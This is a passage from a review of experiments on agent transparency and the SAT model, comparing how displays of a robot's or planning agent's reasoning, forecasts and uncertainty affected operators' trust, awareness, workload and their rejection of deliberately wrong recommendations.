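The students filled in a trust questionnaire with a maximum score of 77 before and after the task. In group 2, average trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7. It fell slightly in the other two groups, from 54.6 to 52.7 in group 1 and from 61.5 to 60.1 in group 3. These changes differed significantly across the three groups (η² = .137), but the comparisons between individual groups were not significant. A separate questionnaire about trust in robots showed no significant difference in how the groups changed.

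Boyce and colleagues suggest that the students trusted the display more when it gave them more than very little information, but trusted it most when it showed only what they felt they needed. If so, their trust depended partly on how well the display suited them, which is separate from how well the robot performed.

The groups' average workload scores ranged from 37 to 41 out of 100 and did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that the extra information required no extra effort, because scores varied widely within each group and, with only 15 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase. Boyce and colleagues said that the small sample made the study more suitable as a pilot. They also described the task as mostly passive, and had set up a camera in case a participant began to fall asleep.

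The same four researchers published two conference papers that year. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found higher trust among participants who received more information. In *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction With An Autonomous Robotic Agent* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2015), participants supervised the robot in simulated urban environments with one of three levels of information. Selkowitz and colleagues concluded that the information helped people calibrate their trust properly without excess workload, but did not support their situation awareness.

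That combination is hard to reconcile with the SAT model, in which better understanding should lead to better-calibrated trust. A display that changes how much people trust the robot without making them more aware of the situation may do so by reassuring them.

The publications from 2015 probably do not report three independent tests. The 2017 paper on display design refers to two recent experiments with the ASM, and the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a later study as the project's third and final one. Most likely, the papers about three displays report one experiment, and the later papers about four displays report another.

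### Four displays and a second task

In *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016) had participants use the four displays to follow the robot and a simulated squad along a route with obstacles. Participants trusted the robot most and had the best situation awareness when the display showed predicted outcomes as well as the robot's plans and reasons. Their workload did not differ between displays.

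Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) later gave a fuller account in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*. Sixty participants monitored the robot while looking for threats in a virtual environment. This made the task more like a soldier's, since watching the robot drew attention away from the surroundings. Besides awareness, trust and workload, the experimenters measured cognitive processing, the usability of the display and participants' confidence in their own awareness.

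Each participant used all four displays, in an order that varied from person to person. Boyce and colleagues had suggested this design after their own experiment. Comparing each person's results across displays makes differences between individuals less likely to hide an effect. But participants can compare the displays too, and some may have guessed that the experimenters expected the fuller ones to do better. This could have influenced their trust ratings more than their answers to factual questions.

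To measure awareness of the robot, the experimenters used questions in the style of SAGAT. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give the results for each of Endsley's levels:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Perception (Level 1 awareness) | No significant difference between displays |
| Comprehension (Level 2 awareness) | Higher with SAT 1+2+3 than with SAT 1+2 |
| Projection (Level 3 awareness) | Higher with SAT 1+2+3 than with SAT 1 or SAT 1+2 |
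| Trust | Higher with SAT 1+2+3 than with SAT 1 or SAT 1+2 |
| Workload | No difference between displays |

The reported effect sizes are .061 and .066 for awareness and .097 for trust. The .061 is for comprehension, while the .066 appears in the same sentence but may be for projection. Both awareness effects are about medium and the effect on trust is somewhat larger, but most of the variation in awareness and trust had other sources.

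Selkowitz and colleagues similarly summarise the 2017 results as showing that higher levels of information increased awareness and trust, with no difference in workload or usability. The detailed comparisons suggest that these gains came mainly from adding the predictions, though the summary could be read to mean that each level helped.

The result for comprehension is surprising because Level 2 information is the part meant to support it. Participants understood the robot's reasoning better with SAT 1+2+3, which added the robot's predictions, than with SAT 1+2, even though both showed the same motivator. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report no gain in comprehension from adding the motivator alone. Such a gain would have been the most direct evidence for the model's claim about Level 2.

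One possible explanation is that soldiers learn little from a motivator unless they also see its predicted consequences. If a robot gives "time" as its reason for crossing open ground, a soldier may wonder why time matters so much. If the display also predicts that the robot will only just meet its deadline, the soldier can see why. If this explanation is right, the levels are less independent in use than Chen and her co-authors suggested.

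### Why uncertainty added nothing

The auras did not improve awareness further, and trust fell slightly but not significantly. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, describe a similar limit across two studies of displays based on the model. Trust increased with transparency up to a point, but showing uncertainty did not raise it further.

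Bhaskara reviewed five transparency experiments, of which only the 2016 ASM experiment measured situation awareness. She concluded that too much information might overwhelm operators. The ASM results offer limited support for this, because participants did not report a higher workload or find the fullest display harder to use. Cognitive processing did increase with the higher levels of information, as Chen and colleagues had expected in 2014, but awareness also improved when the display added predictions.

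Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that participants didn't need the uncertainty information for this task. It is most useful to somebody who has to decide whether to act on what the robot has detected. A soldier who sees an aura around a possible obstacle could send someone to check it or choose another route, but the participants had no such choice. Bhaskara notes that an experiment with the multi-vehicle planner found the opposite pattern for trust, which increased only when the display included uncertainty. In that experiment, participants had to choose between plans.

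The lack of control also limits what the ASM experiments can show about trust. The robot made no recommendations for participants to accept or reject, so the experimenters could not measure proper use or proper disuse, or test whether people's trust would lead to good decisions.

The Army Research Laboratory's press release, *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018), adds that participants rated the robot as more trustworthy, intelligent and human-like when it conveyed more information. This impression could be a drawback if the robot makes mistakes, because people may check a robot less carefully when its display makes it seem intelligent.

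The awareness results are more useful because the questions had right and wrong answers. These results give some reason to put predictions on a soldier's display, although a person at a computer in a quiet room can look at a screen far more often than a soldier on patrol can. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues planned to add controls to the module so that people could, for example, change the priority of the robot's constraints. Later studies of the squad robot introduced errors and two-way communication.

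## The convoy route adviser and the limits of showing reasoning

RoboLeader is an agent that advises the operator of a small convoy. Participants in the RoboLeader experiments had to accept or reject the agent's advice, a third of which was wrong, whereas participants in the squad robot experiments could only watch. The RoboLeader experiments can therefore test whether people make better decisions when they see an agent's reasons, as Chen and colleagues predicted in 2014.

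RoboLeader is software that lets one person manage several robots through a single agent. The robots can steer themselves and avoid collisions, while RoboLeader collects their information, plans routes and sends them commands. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, this arrangement reduced operators' workload and improved their performance in earlier studies. But in a 2013 study by Julia Wright and colleagues, operators showed automation bias when RoboLeader had a high level of autonomy. Automation bias is a form of complacency in which people follow a machine's decision instead of making their own.

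In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues were less sure about that finding. The operators may have been complacent, or may have realised they didn't know enough to overrule the agent. Someone who can't see why an agent chose a route has few grounds for rejecting it, so accepting it may be reasonable. In their next two experiments, they kept RoboLeader's autonomy fixed and varied how much of its reasoning operators could see. RoboLeader proposed a route, and the operator decided whether to take it.

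Wright's doctoral dissertation, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (2016), covers the same two experiments. The team also published conference papers that appear to use the same data, so agreement between these publications does not count as replication.

### Three messages and eighteen decisions

Sixty people completed each experiment, with 20 seeing each of three types of message from RoboLeader. Wright and colleagues recruited them through the University of Central Florida, and their average age was 21. The results excluded five others who fell asleep during their sessions.

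After about an hour and a half of training, each participant guided a convoy through three simulated missions of about 30 minutes each. The convoy consisted of the participant's own crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route, and a commander reported by text message whether a hazard was real or had cleared. As the convoy approached a hazard, RoboLeader recommended a detour.

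The adviser made six recommendations per mission, two of them wrong, so each participant received 12 right and 6 wrong recommendations in total. To catch a wrong one, participants had to connect it with a message from the commander. Everyone received these messages, so even participants who weren't shown the adviser's reasons had enough information to choose correctly.

They also had plenty to distract them. They watched camera feeds for threats and answered 18 questions per mission, which looked like requests from the commander but tested their situation awareness. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units.

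| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reason | A notice that RoboLeader recommends a new route | The same notice |
| Reason | "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED" | A list of hazards with their weight in the decision, such as "Dense Fog (L)" |
| Reason and age | "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED, TOR: 1 [hr]" | The same list with the age of each report, such as "Dense Fog (L), TOR: 4" |

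IED stands for "improvised explosive device" and TOR for "time of report", which here means how many hours ago RoboLeader received the information. The letters H, M and L show whether a hazard counted heavily, moderately or little in RoboLeader's recommendation. Wright and colleagues treated the information's age as a further degree of reasoning transparency, which is debatable.

The researchers scored complacency by giving a participant one point for each wrong recommendation accepted, up to six. In the 2014 model's usage matrix, this score counts misuse, which can include careful mistakes as well as complacency. They therefore also timed each decision, reasoning that a quick wrong answer suggests little thought. They had an eye tracker, but the Army report uses its data on pupil size and fixations to estimate workload and does not establish whether participants had read the commander's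 messages before deciding.

In the first experiment, participants saw no hazards on the detour, and the experimenters told them it was at least as safe as the original route. Taking the detour when in doubt was therefore a sensible precaution. Some of the acceptances counted as complacency may have come from people who thought about the choice and decided to be cautious.

### A reason helped, but the report's age did not

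The averages from the first experiment were:

| Measure | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust score (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations when they saw no reason, and about one in five when they saw a reason. Adding the report's age raised the figure to 44 percent, close to the level without any reason. Both changes were statistically significant. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong recommendations, six were in the group that saw no reasons.

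The reason probably helped because operators then knew what to check. If RoboLeader gives a possible bomb as its reason, the operator can look for the commander's latest message about that bomb. Without a reason, the operator has to work out which hazard prompted the recommendation.

Participants who saw a reason still accepted about 91 percent of the right recommendations, so they had not simply become more suspicious. They were better at telling good advice from bad, which d′ measures. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was roughly 1.4 without a reason, 2.2 with one, and 1.7 when the age of the information was also shown.

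The evidence on overall route choice is weaker. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have made 12 correct decisions, and even the best group made fewer than four more than that. The improvement from 14.1 to 15.7 narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for significance (p = .053), and the drop to 14.7 was not significant. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that performance decreased and automation bias increased when participants saw more of the reasoning. The Army report's figures support the increase in automation bias much better than the decrease in performance.

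Trust was lowest in the group that made the best decisions. Wright and colleagues had expected a reason to raise trust, but lower trust is appropriate for an agent that is wrong a third of the time, and the 2014 model allows for it. Participants who also saw the report's age trusted RoboLeader significantly more than those who saw only the reason, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations, so choosing a display by trust scores alone would have favored the wrong one.

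The reason did not significantly improve participants' comprehension of the situation, although Level 2 information is meant to support comprehension. The squad robot's motivator had not produced a reported gain in comprehension on its own either. Reasons are expected to improve decisions by improving comprehension, but neither programme provided evidence of that gain in comprehension. A reason may help with the decision at hand without improving the operator's wider understanding of the mission, which the commander's questions tested.

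### When operators could see both routes

In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on the detour as well as on the original route. RoboLeader's reasons were longer because they covered both routes and included a weight for each hazard.

| Measure | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
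| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Trust score (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

None of the differences between the three messages was significant. Again, the group that saw the report's age accepted the most wrong recommendations, but with 20 people per group this could easily be chance.

Even when given no reason, participants accepted far fewer wrong recommendations than in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency. However, participants also rejected nearly a third of the good recommendations, compared with about 7 percent before. Without a reason, d′ was about 1.5, close to the 1.4 in the first experiment. The extra icons seem to have made people more willing to reject recommendations without making them much better at telling when they should. Wright and colleagues acknowledge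 later in the report that the icons gave participants more reasons to reject the advice, and that the low misuse is not very informative by itself.

Differences between people mattered more in this experiment. Participants filled in the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation, and Wright and colleagues split them into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half. Low scorers rejected more of the wrong recommendations overall. In separate comparisons, the two halves did equally well when RoboLeader gave no reason for its recommendations. Low scorers did better when it gave a reason, and the gap was wider when it also gave the report's age.

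The statistics don't establish that reasons help only people who are not prone to complacency, because the interaction between the message and a person's complacency score was not significant. The group that saw a reason without the age also had only five low scorers, against 15 high scorers. In the first experiment, scores on the same questionnaire had no detectable effect on how many wrong recommendations people rejected.

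It is also doubtful that the scale measured complacency here. High scorers wrongly rejected more good advice and trusted RoboLeader less, which is the opposite of what complacent people would be expected to do. They may have found the task harder. In the 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, high scorers caught more of the automation's failures. A designer who used this questionnaire to decide which operators should see an agent's reasons would be relying on very uncertain evidence.

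Together, the two experiments suggest that a reason is most useful when the operator has little other information, although the second experiment changed both the map and the messages, so it can't isolate the cause. In a later U.S. Army article, Wright said that the usefulness of transparency depends on context, and that researchers need to find out which tasks require a deeper understanding of an agent's reasoning. Chen, Barnes and colleagues say in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent, but they name only the squad robot and the planner for several vehicles, and the RoboLeader results don't fit that pattern.

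### Ambiguity or too much information?

Wright and colleagues think the report's age did harm because it was ambiguous. They told participants what the number meant but not how to use it. A six-hour-old report of fog is probably out of date, but a bomb spotted six hours ago may well still be there. Participants who could not decide how to interpret the number may have deferred to RoboLeader.

The other explanation is that participants had too much to take in. Wright and colleagues also mention this in the Army report. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) favour a version of it, suggesting that people who saw no reasons were complacent, while those who saw the most were more likely overwhelmed by the "amount and/or type of information". That wording covers both explanations, but they call for different remedies. A designer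 should explain an ambiguous number or replace it with something clearer, but should cut information if there is too much of it. Two-way communication, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a remedy for overload, might help in either case.

Overload is the less convincing explanation for the first experiment. The message was only one number longer, and once a participant had acknowledged it, the simulation paused until they made a choice. Overall workload did not rise. Participants who saw the age were significantly better at noticing what was around them than those who saw only the reason. They also reported less time pressure and frustration, although these differences did not meet the strict threshold Wright and colleagues had set for separate ratings. If the extra number had exceeded what people could hold in mind, those with a small working memory should have been affected most,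 but Wright and colleagues found no sign of this.

The spread of results also fits the idea that it was unclear how to use the report's age. Six of the 12 people who made all 18 decisions correctly had seen the age, so it evidently did not hurt everybody, as one would expect if each participant made up their own rule for using it.

However, low time pressure and good awareness of the surroundings could also mean that participants had stopped paying much attention to the route. Wright and colleagues suspect that they watched the cameras instead. The decision times are inconclusive. Wrong acceptances took about 8 seconds both with no reason and with the age, but only 6 seconds with the reason alone. The faster decisions could indicate complacency, but the group shown the reason alone also accepted the fewest wrong recommendations.

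Overload is more plausible in the second experiment, where the messages were much longer. Participants who saw the report's age spotted an average of 40 threats on the cameras, compared with 48 for those who saw only the reasons, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong recommendations in one analysis, but a comparison of high and low scorers found no difference in how many they rejected. However, participants who saw the age accepted fewer wrong recommendations than their counterparts in the first experiment, which is evidence against overload and the opposite of what Wright and colleagues had predicted.

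A third possibility is that participants understood the number but drew the wrong conclusion from it. "1 hour" may make a warning seem recent and reliable even though the commander has since cleared the hazard. Sorting the wrong recommendations by the age of the report would be a fairly easy way to check. If participants mostly accepted the ones with recent reports, that would suggest this explanation, whereas accepting old and recent ones equally often would make confusion or overload more likely.

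To separate the effects of ambiguity and overload, an experimenter would need to vary the message's length and clarity independently. Four groups would be enough, and all of them would learn in training that the commander's messages take precedence, so that no group had an advantage in spotting wrong advice.

| Message | Misuse if the age is ambiguous | Misuse if there is too much information |
| --- | --- | --- |
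| Reason only | Low | Low |
| Reason and age, with no guidance | High | High |
| Reason and age, after training in how to use the age | Low | High |
| Reason and distance to the hazard, which the map already shows | Low | High |

The last two groups are the most important because their messages are as long as the one that caused trouble, but participants should have no difficulty interpreting them. The experimenter could also repeat the test without the camera task. Removing that task should reduce the harm if participants had too much to do, but make much less difference if they didn't know what the number was for.

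## The planner for several unmanned vehicles

The agent in the IMPACT project (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, where "UxV" means any unmanned vehicle) proposes plans for a team of unmanned vehicles, and the operator chooses between two plans for each mission. As with RoboLeader, some of the agent's advice is wrong, so experimenters can count how often people accept good advice and reject bad advice. RoboLeader's messages gave only reasons, while the IMPACT displays also gave forecasts and uncertainty. The IMPACT experiments therefore tested all three levels of the SAT model on people making decisions.

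### Calling plays

IMPACT's method of control is based on American football, in which a team calls a play and the players already know their parts. The operator picks a play, which is a template for a joint manoeuvre such as searching a sector, and the agent proposes which vehicles should carry it out. The operator therefore does not have to steer each vehicle by hand.

In the experiments, participants used two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats to defend a military base. A simulated commander sent them missions, and the agent proposed two plans for each: Plan A, its recommendation, and Plan B, its fallback. The participant had to judge which plan better suited the commander's intent, given the vehicles' speed, coverage and equipment. The screen was an adaptation of Fusion, an interface from the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

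Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions. In those missions the agent lacked information that the participant had, such as a change in what the commander wanted.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues reported one experiment with this task in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues reported another in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). They had given an early account of it in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016).

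### One mission on three displays

The example below uses messages from the Stowers experiment, which Bhaskara describes in her review. The commander's message and the details of Plan B are invented.

The participant first watches the positions and status of the six vehicles while four intelligence messages arrive, only two of which matter for the coming mission. According to one of these two, the commander expects a long search and wants vehicles that can stay out for hours. The commander then orders a search for a man on the base. The agent's Plan A sends an aircraft called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther, while Plan B sends two slower vehicles that carry more fuel.

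| Display | What it shows | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAT 1+2 | The plans, how much weight the agent gives to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, and its reasons | Hawk is the fastest aircraft, and Panther can avoid pedestrians |
| SAT 1+2+3 | The same, plus how well the agent expects each plan to do on those four points | Hawk should arrive first, and Panther should move quickly along the base road |
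| SAT 1+2+3+U | The same, plus what the agent does not know and what it has assumed instead | The length of the search is unknown, and the agent assumes that the man will be found quickly |

With SAT 1+2, the participant can see that the agent favours speed, but to reject Plan A they have to remember the commander's message, work out that a long search makes fuel more important, and notice that the agent has given fuel too little weight. The forecast in SAT 1+2+3 makes the plans easier to compare, but it is based on the same mistaken assumption. SAT 1+2+3+U states that assumption explicitly, and the commander's message clearly contradicts it.

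This suggests that uncertainty information should mainly help people reject wrong plans. It will help most when the agent is uncertain about something the operator knows. If the agent had assumed a short search without recording any uncertainty, the fullest display would have shown no more uncertainty than the others.

### Reasons, then everything else

Mercado and colleagues had each participant use three displays. SAT 1 showed only a plan, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat". SAT 1+2 added a text box with the agent's reasons and a wheel-shaped graphic. The size and colour of the wheel's wedges showed how factors such as speed and coverage influenced the recommendation. The fullest display added Level 3 information, including uncertainty. Wedges and vehicle icons became see-through to show uncertainty about them, and the display might include a note that the effect of fog on a vehicle's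 speed was uncertain.

Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over SAT 1. Subtracting the gains from those rates gives the rates for SAT 1, and the last two rows are calculated from the rates and the share of wrong advice.

| Measure | SAT 1 | SAT 1+2 | SAT 1+2+3, with uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
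| All decisions correct | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| d′ | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

A participant who accepted every recommendation would have been right 62.5 percent of the time, and people who saw only the bare plan did little better. Seeing the planner's reasons helped them accept right plans and reject wrong ones. The fullest display raised acceptance of right plans by two more points, which was not significant, but it significantly raised rejection of wrong plans, by 14 points.

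These results are the clearest support for the 2014 prediction that transparency would increase both proper use and proper disuse. In the second RoboLeader experiment, extra information about the surroundings seemed to make people reject more recommendations, whether right or wrong. With this planner, people rejected many more wrong plans without rejecting more right ones.

Participants did not take longer to decide with the fuller displays. In their review of 17 experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) report that participants' workload did not rise either, as measured by both a questionnaire and eye tracking. Chen and colleagues had expected more information to take more effort to read, but in this task the displays also saved effort, because participants who saw only the plan had to look up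 and compare the vehicles' capabilities themselves.

The questionnaire measured trust in different parts of the agent's work separately. Trust in how the agent analysed information did not differ between displays. Mercado and colleagues had expected this, because all the information the displays gave about the agent was accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong. Trust in the agent's suggestions and decisions was higher with the fullest display than with the one that showed only the plan.

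Mercado and colleagues analysed trust only after the first block of missions, when each participant had used just one display. They therefore compared trust between different groups of people, but compared decision rates across displays for the same people. The agent was wrong in roughly a third of cases in both this programme and RoboLeader, yet the trust result conflicts with that of the first RoboLeader experiment, in which the group that made the best decisions trusted the agent least.

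### Separating forecasts from uncertainty

The Mercado experiment added forecasts and uncertainty together in its fullest display, so it could not show which of them had helped people catch wrong plans. This matters to designers because they could simplify the screen by leaving out the uncertainty if the forecasts produced the gain, but otherwise they might remove the most useful information.

Stowers and colleagues therefore dropped the display that showed only the plan and tested uncertainty in a separate display. Their participants used the three displays in the example above. They accepted correct plans and rejected incorrect ones most often with SAT 1+2+3+U, and both rates were significantly higher than with SAT 1+2.

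This supports the general finding that the fullest display leads to the best decisions, but it only partly answers the question behind the experiment. SAT 1+2+3+U adds both forecasts and uncertainty to SAT 1+2, so comparing those two displays can't separate the effects of the two additions, which was also the problem with the Mercado experiment. Isolating the effect of uncertainty requires comparing SAT 1+2+3+U with SAT 1+2+3, and that pair was not among the significant differences in decisions that the team first reported. Bhaskara also noted that the 2016 account left out the statistics needed to tell whether each addition had improved acceptance of correct plans.

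The Stowers experiment had no bare-plan display, so every participant saw the agent's reasons and the experiment could not confirm that reasons help. For this task, the evidence that they help comes from the Mercado experiment.

### Slower decisions and lower usability scores

The two experiments agree on decisions and workload, but they disagree on several other measures.

| Measure | Mercado experiment | Stowers experiment |
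| --- | --- | --- |
| Response time | No difference | Longer with SAT 1+2+3+U than with SAT 1+2 |
| Workload | No difference | No difference |
| Trust in the agent's analysis | No difference | Highest with SAT 1+2+3+U |
| Trust in its suggestions | Higher with the fullest display than with the bare plan | Highest with SAT 1+2+3 |
| Usability | Higher with both fuller displays than with the bare plan | Highest with SAT 1+2+3, lowest with SAT 1+2+3+U |

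The slower decisions in the Stowers experiment were probably due to the amount of text. The fullest display showed a forecast, the reasons for two plans, what the agent did not know, and what it had assumed. The delay may be worthwhile in an hour-long search but could be dangerous if a boat is approaching the base at speed.

The usability results differ less than they first appear to. Both experiments used the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire with statements such as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently". In the Mercado experiment, scores rose when the display included reasons, and adding uncertainty after that made no significant difference. Adding uncertainty seems to have reduced usability in the Stowers experiment, where the notes about it were longer.

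*Intelligent Agent Transparency* also drew on a focus group and flash tests, in which people typically see a screen for a moment and say what they noticed. It concluded that usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, but participants performed better and relied more on key parts of the screen. A designer who chose between these displays by user preference would probably have dropped the one that led to the best decisions.

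Both experiments showed uncertainty in pictures and words, and the researchers did not test the two formats separately. A see-through icon takes less time to read than a sentence, but it cannot show an operator what the agent has assumed. If the sentence is what helps people catch wrong plans, replacing it with an icon would improve speed and usability but sacrifice the main benefit.

The wording may also help explain why uncertainty information had a greater effect here than the squad robot's auras did. The auras marked doubtful detections without showing their implications, while the IMPACT messages concerned assumptions that could change which plan was better.

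### A helicopter crew and its unmanned aircraft

Neither IMPACT experiment, as reported in 2016, measured situation awareness. According to the SAT model, people decide better because they understand the agent better. Participants did decide better, but their decision rates can't establish whether understanding was the reason. They might have followed a simpler rule, such as rejecting Plan A whenever the display listed something as uncertain.

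An experiment by Roth and colleagues (2020), involving a helicopter crew working with unmanned aircraft, comes closer to testing this link. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the fuller display added symbols for the agent's reasoning, such as the events that justified its intervention, along with projected outcomes and uncertainties. Participants checked whether the agent's proposals broke the mission constraints they had been given.

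The symbols improved the crew's awareness of mission planning and system management, as measured with SAGAT, and the crew checked proposals faster. The Stowers experiment, by contrast, found a delay. A symbol for the event that prompted a proposal may show the crew where to look without making them read several sentences of explanation first.

On a second measure, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rated their own awareness, and the ratings did not change with the display. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness rather than the awareness itself. If so, the participants knew more without feeling more confident, which is safer than gaining only confidence.

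As in the IMPACT experiments, the fuller display added several kinds of information at once, so the result supports the combination rather than any particular level. Research in this area has also seldom tested the people who would use these systems. Of the 17 experiments in the review, 12 used non-experts, and the four that used experts recruited nuclear plant operators, airline pilots and car drivers.

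### Australian tests with a less reliable display

Researchers in Australia have since run several experiments with a simpler task related to IMPACT. An agent called the Recommender proposes one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission. Which vehicle is better depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, each weighted by a percentage. Symbols on a map mark conditions, such as rain or thunderstorms, that raise or lower a vehicle's scores. The Recommender adjusts the scores for these conditions and labels the vehicle it rates higher Plan A.

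An early experiment in this line, which Bhaskara and colleagues published in 2021, gives reason for caution about the model. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which reports a later experiment with the Recommender, people in the 2021 experiment agreed with the agent more readily with more transparency, rejected its wrong advice less often and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

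Van de Merwe and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment as evidence that transparency makes decisions more accurate. Both descriptions could be correct. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right. With a sparse display, an operator accepts 56 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, making 71 correct decisions. With a fuller display, the operator accepts 69 of the right ones but rejects only 7 of the wrong ones, making 76 correct decisions. Accuracy has risen, but d′ has fallen from about 0.9 to 0.8, and the operator now misses 18 of the agent's 25 mistakes instead of 10. Few people would consider the fuller display an improvement in a task where those mistakes could cost lives.

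*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the effect depends on how often the agent errs. The study assigned 193 participants to four groups, each of which completed 120 missions. The Recommender gave accurate information in 65 percent of missions for two groups and 90 percent for the other two. At each level of reliability, one group saw the Recommender's final scores, and the other also saw how it calculated them.

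Under the experiment's unusually strict definition, an acceptance was correct only if participants chose Plan A when it was right and also said correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. The Recommender sometimes reached the right answer despite an error in its calculations. In the IMPACT experiments, accepting such a plan would have counted as correct even if the participant missed the error.

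The fuller display made participants faster and more accurate, and lowered their workload. It also removed the extra disuse that an unreliable agent would otherwise cause, because people could see when its calculation was sound and stopped rejecting good advice. But it did not reduce the misuse that came with a highly reliable agent. Gegoff and colleagues think people who have learned to expect good advice may become complacent and not check the display closely enough to notice a rare mistake.

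The 2024 experiment found a similar imbalance with an agent that was right 75 percent of the time. Each of 131 undergraduates completed 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a fuller one. The sparse display showed only how important each factor was. The fuller one showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor and how it produced that rating.

With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the correct recommendations. This effect was large, with a partial η² of .34 (a version of η² that leaves out variation caused by the experiment's other factors). Participants also decided faster, reported less workload, trusted the Recommender more and found it easier to use. But they did not reject more of the wrong recommendations. Their d′ rose because they accepted more correct ones, and they also became more inclined to agree with the agent in general.

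### Why people caught wrong plans in one task and missed them in the other

The fullest IMPACT display raised the rejection of wrong plans from 55 to 81 percent, while the 2024 display did not raise it. The results probably differ because the mistakes came from different sources. In the Mercado experiment, the display was always accurate, and when a plan was wrong, the reason was in the intelligence messages. The display showed participants what the agent had considered, and they could compare this with what they had read.

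The fuller display repeated the mistakes in the Recommender's calculation. If the Recommender left out a rainstorm, the rain symbol was missing from its bar chart, and the bar still showed the vehicle's original score. A participant could catch this only by checking the chart against the map. With the sparse display, participants had to do much of the calculation themselves, which gave them a fair chance of reaching a different answer. The fuller display showed a finished calculation, with a green border around the better score. Some participants may have simply adopted it, which would help explain the faster decisions and lower workload.

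This explanation is plausible but untested, because the tasks differ in other ways too. IMPACT's advice was wrong in 37.5 percent of missions, compared with 25 percent for the Recommender, and more frequent errors give people more reason to check. The Recommender's display also did not show what information the agent lacked.

In the 2024 experiment, about half the participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these meant 90 and 60 percent. This information brought no overall benefit. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, participants rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, took longer and reported more workload. The fuller display did not help them be more selective about which advice to reject in these cases.

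A confidence level warns an operator to be careful but does not show what to check. The IMPACT notes identified a specific unknown, such as the length of a search or the effect of fog, which an operator could compare with the intelligence messages. The 2024 paper similarly distinguishes doubt about surrounding conditions from doubt about the advice itself. The SAT model puts likelihood and uncertainty together in Level 3, but a display could include either one alone, and these results suggest that they affect decisions differently.

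People might benefit from seeing the agent's reasoning or simply from having more information about the vehicles. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated these two possibilities by giving participants extra information with and without a recommendation. They predicted that the information would help more without a recommendation, when participants had to decide by themselves. Participants did seem to examine the information more closely without a recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they received one. In this task, then, the extra information helped people judge a proposal but did not help them choose a vehicle unaided.

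## The 2018 revision: two-way communication between human and agent

In the IMPACT search mission, the operator knew from the commander's message that the search would be long, but the agent assumed it would be short. The operator could reject Plan A and choose Plan B but could not pass the message on to the agent, so the agent might make the same wrong assumption next time. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues revised the SAT model so that information would flow in both directions, and called the result the Dynamic SAT model.

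They had been working on the revision since at least September 2016, when they submitted the paper. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, a two-page conference paper by Chen, Selkowitz and colleagues (2017), briefly described an expanded model that included teamwork.

### Why one-way reporting was not enough

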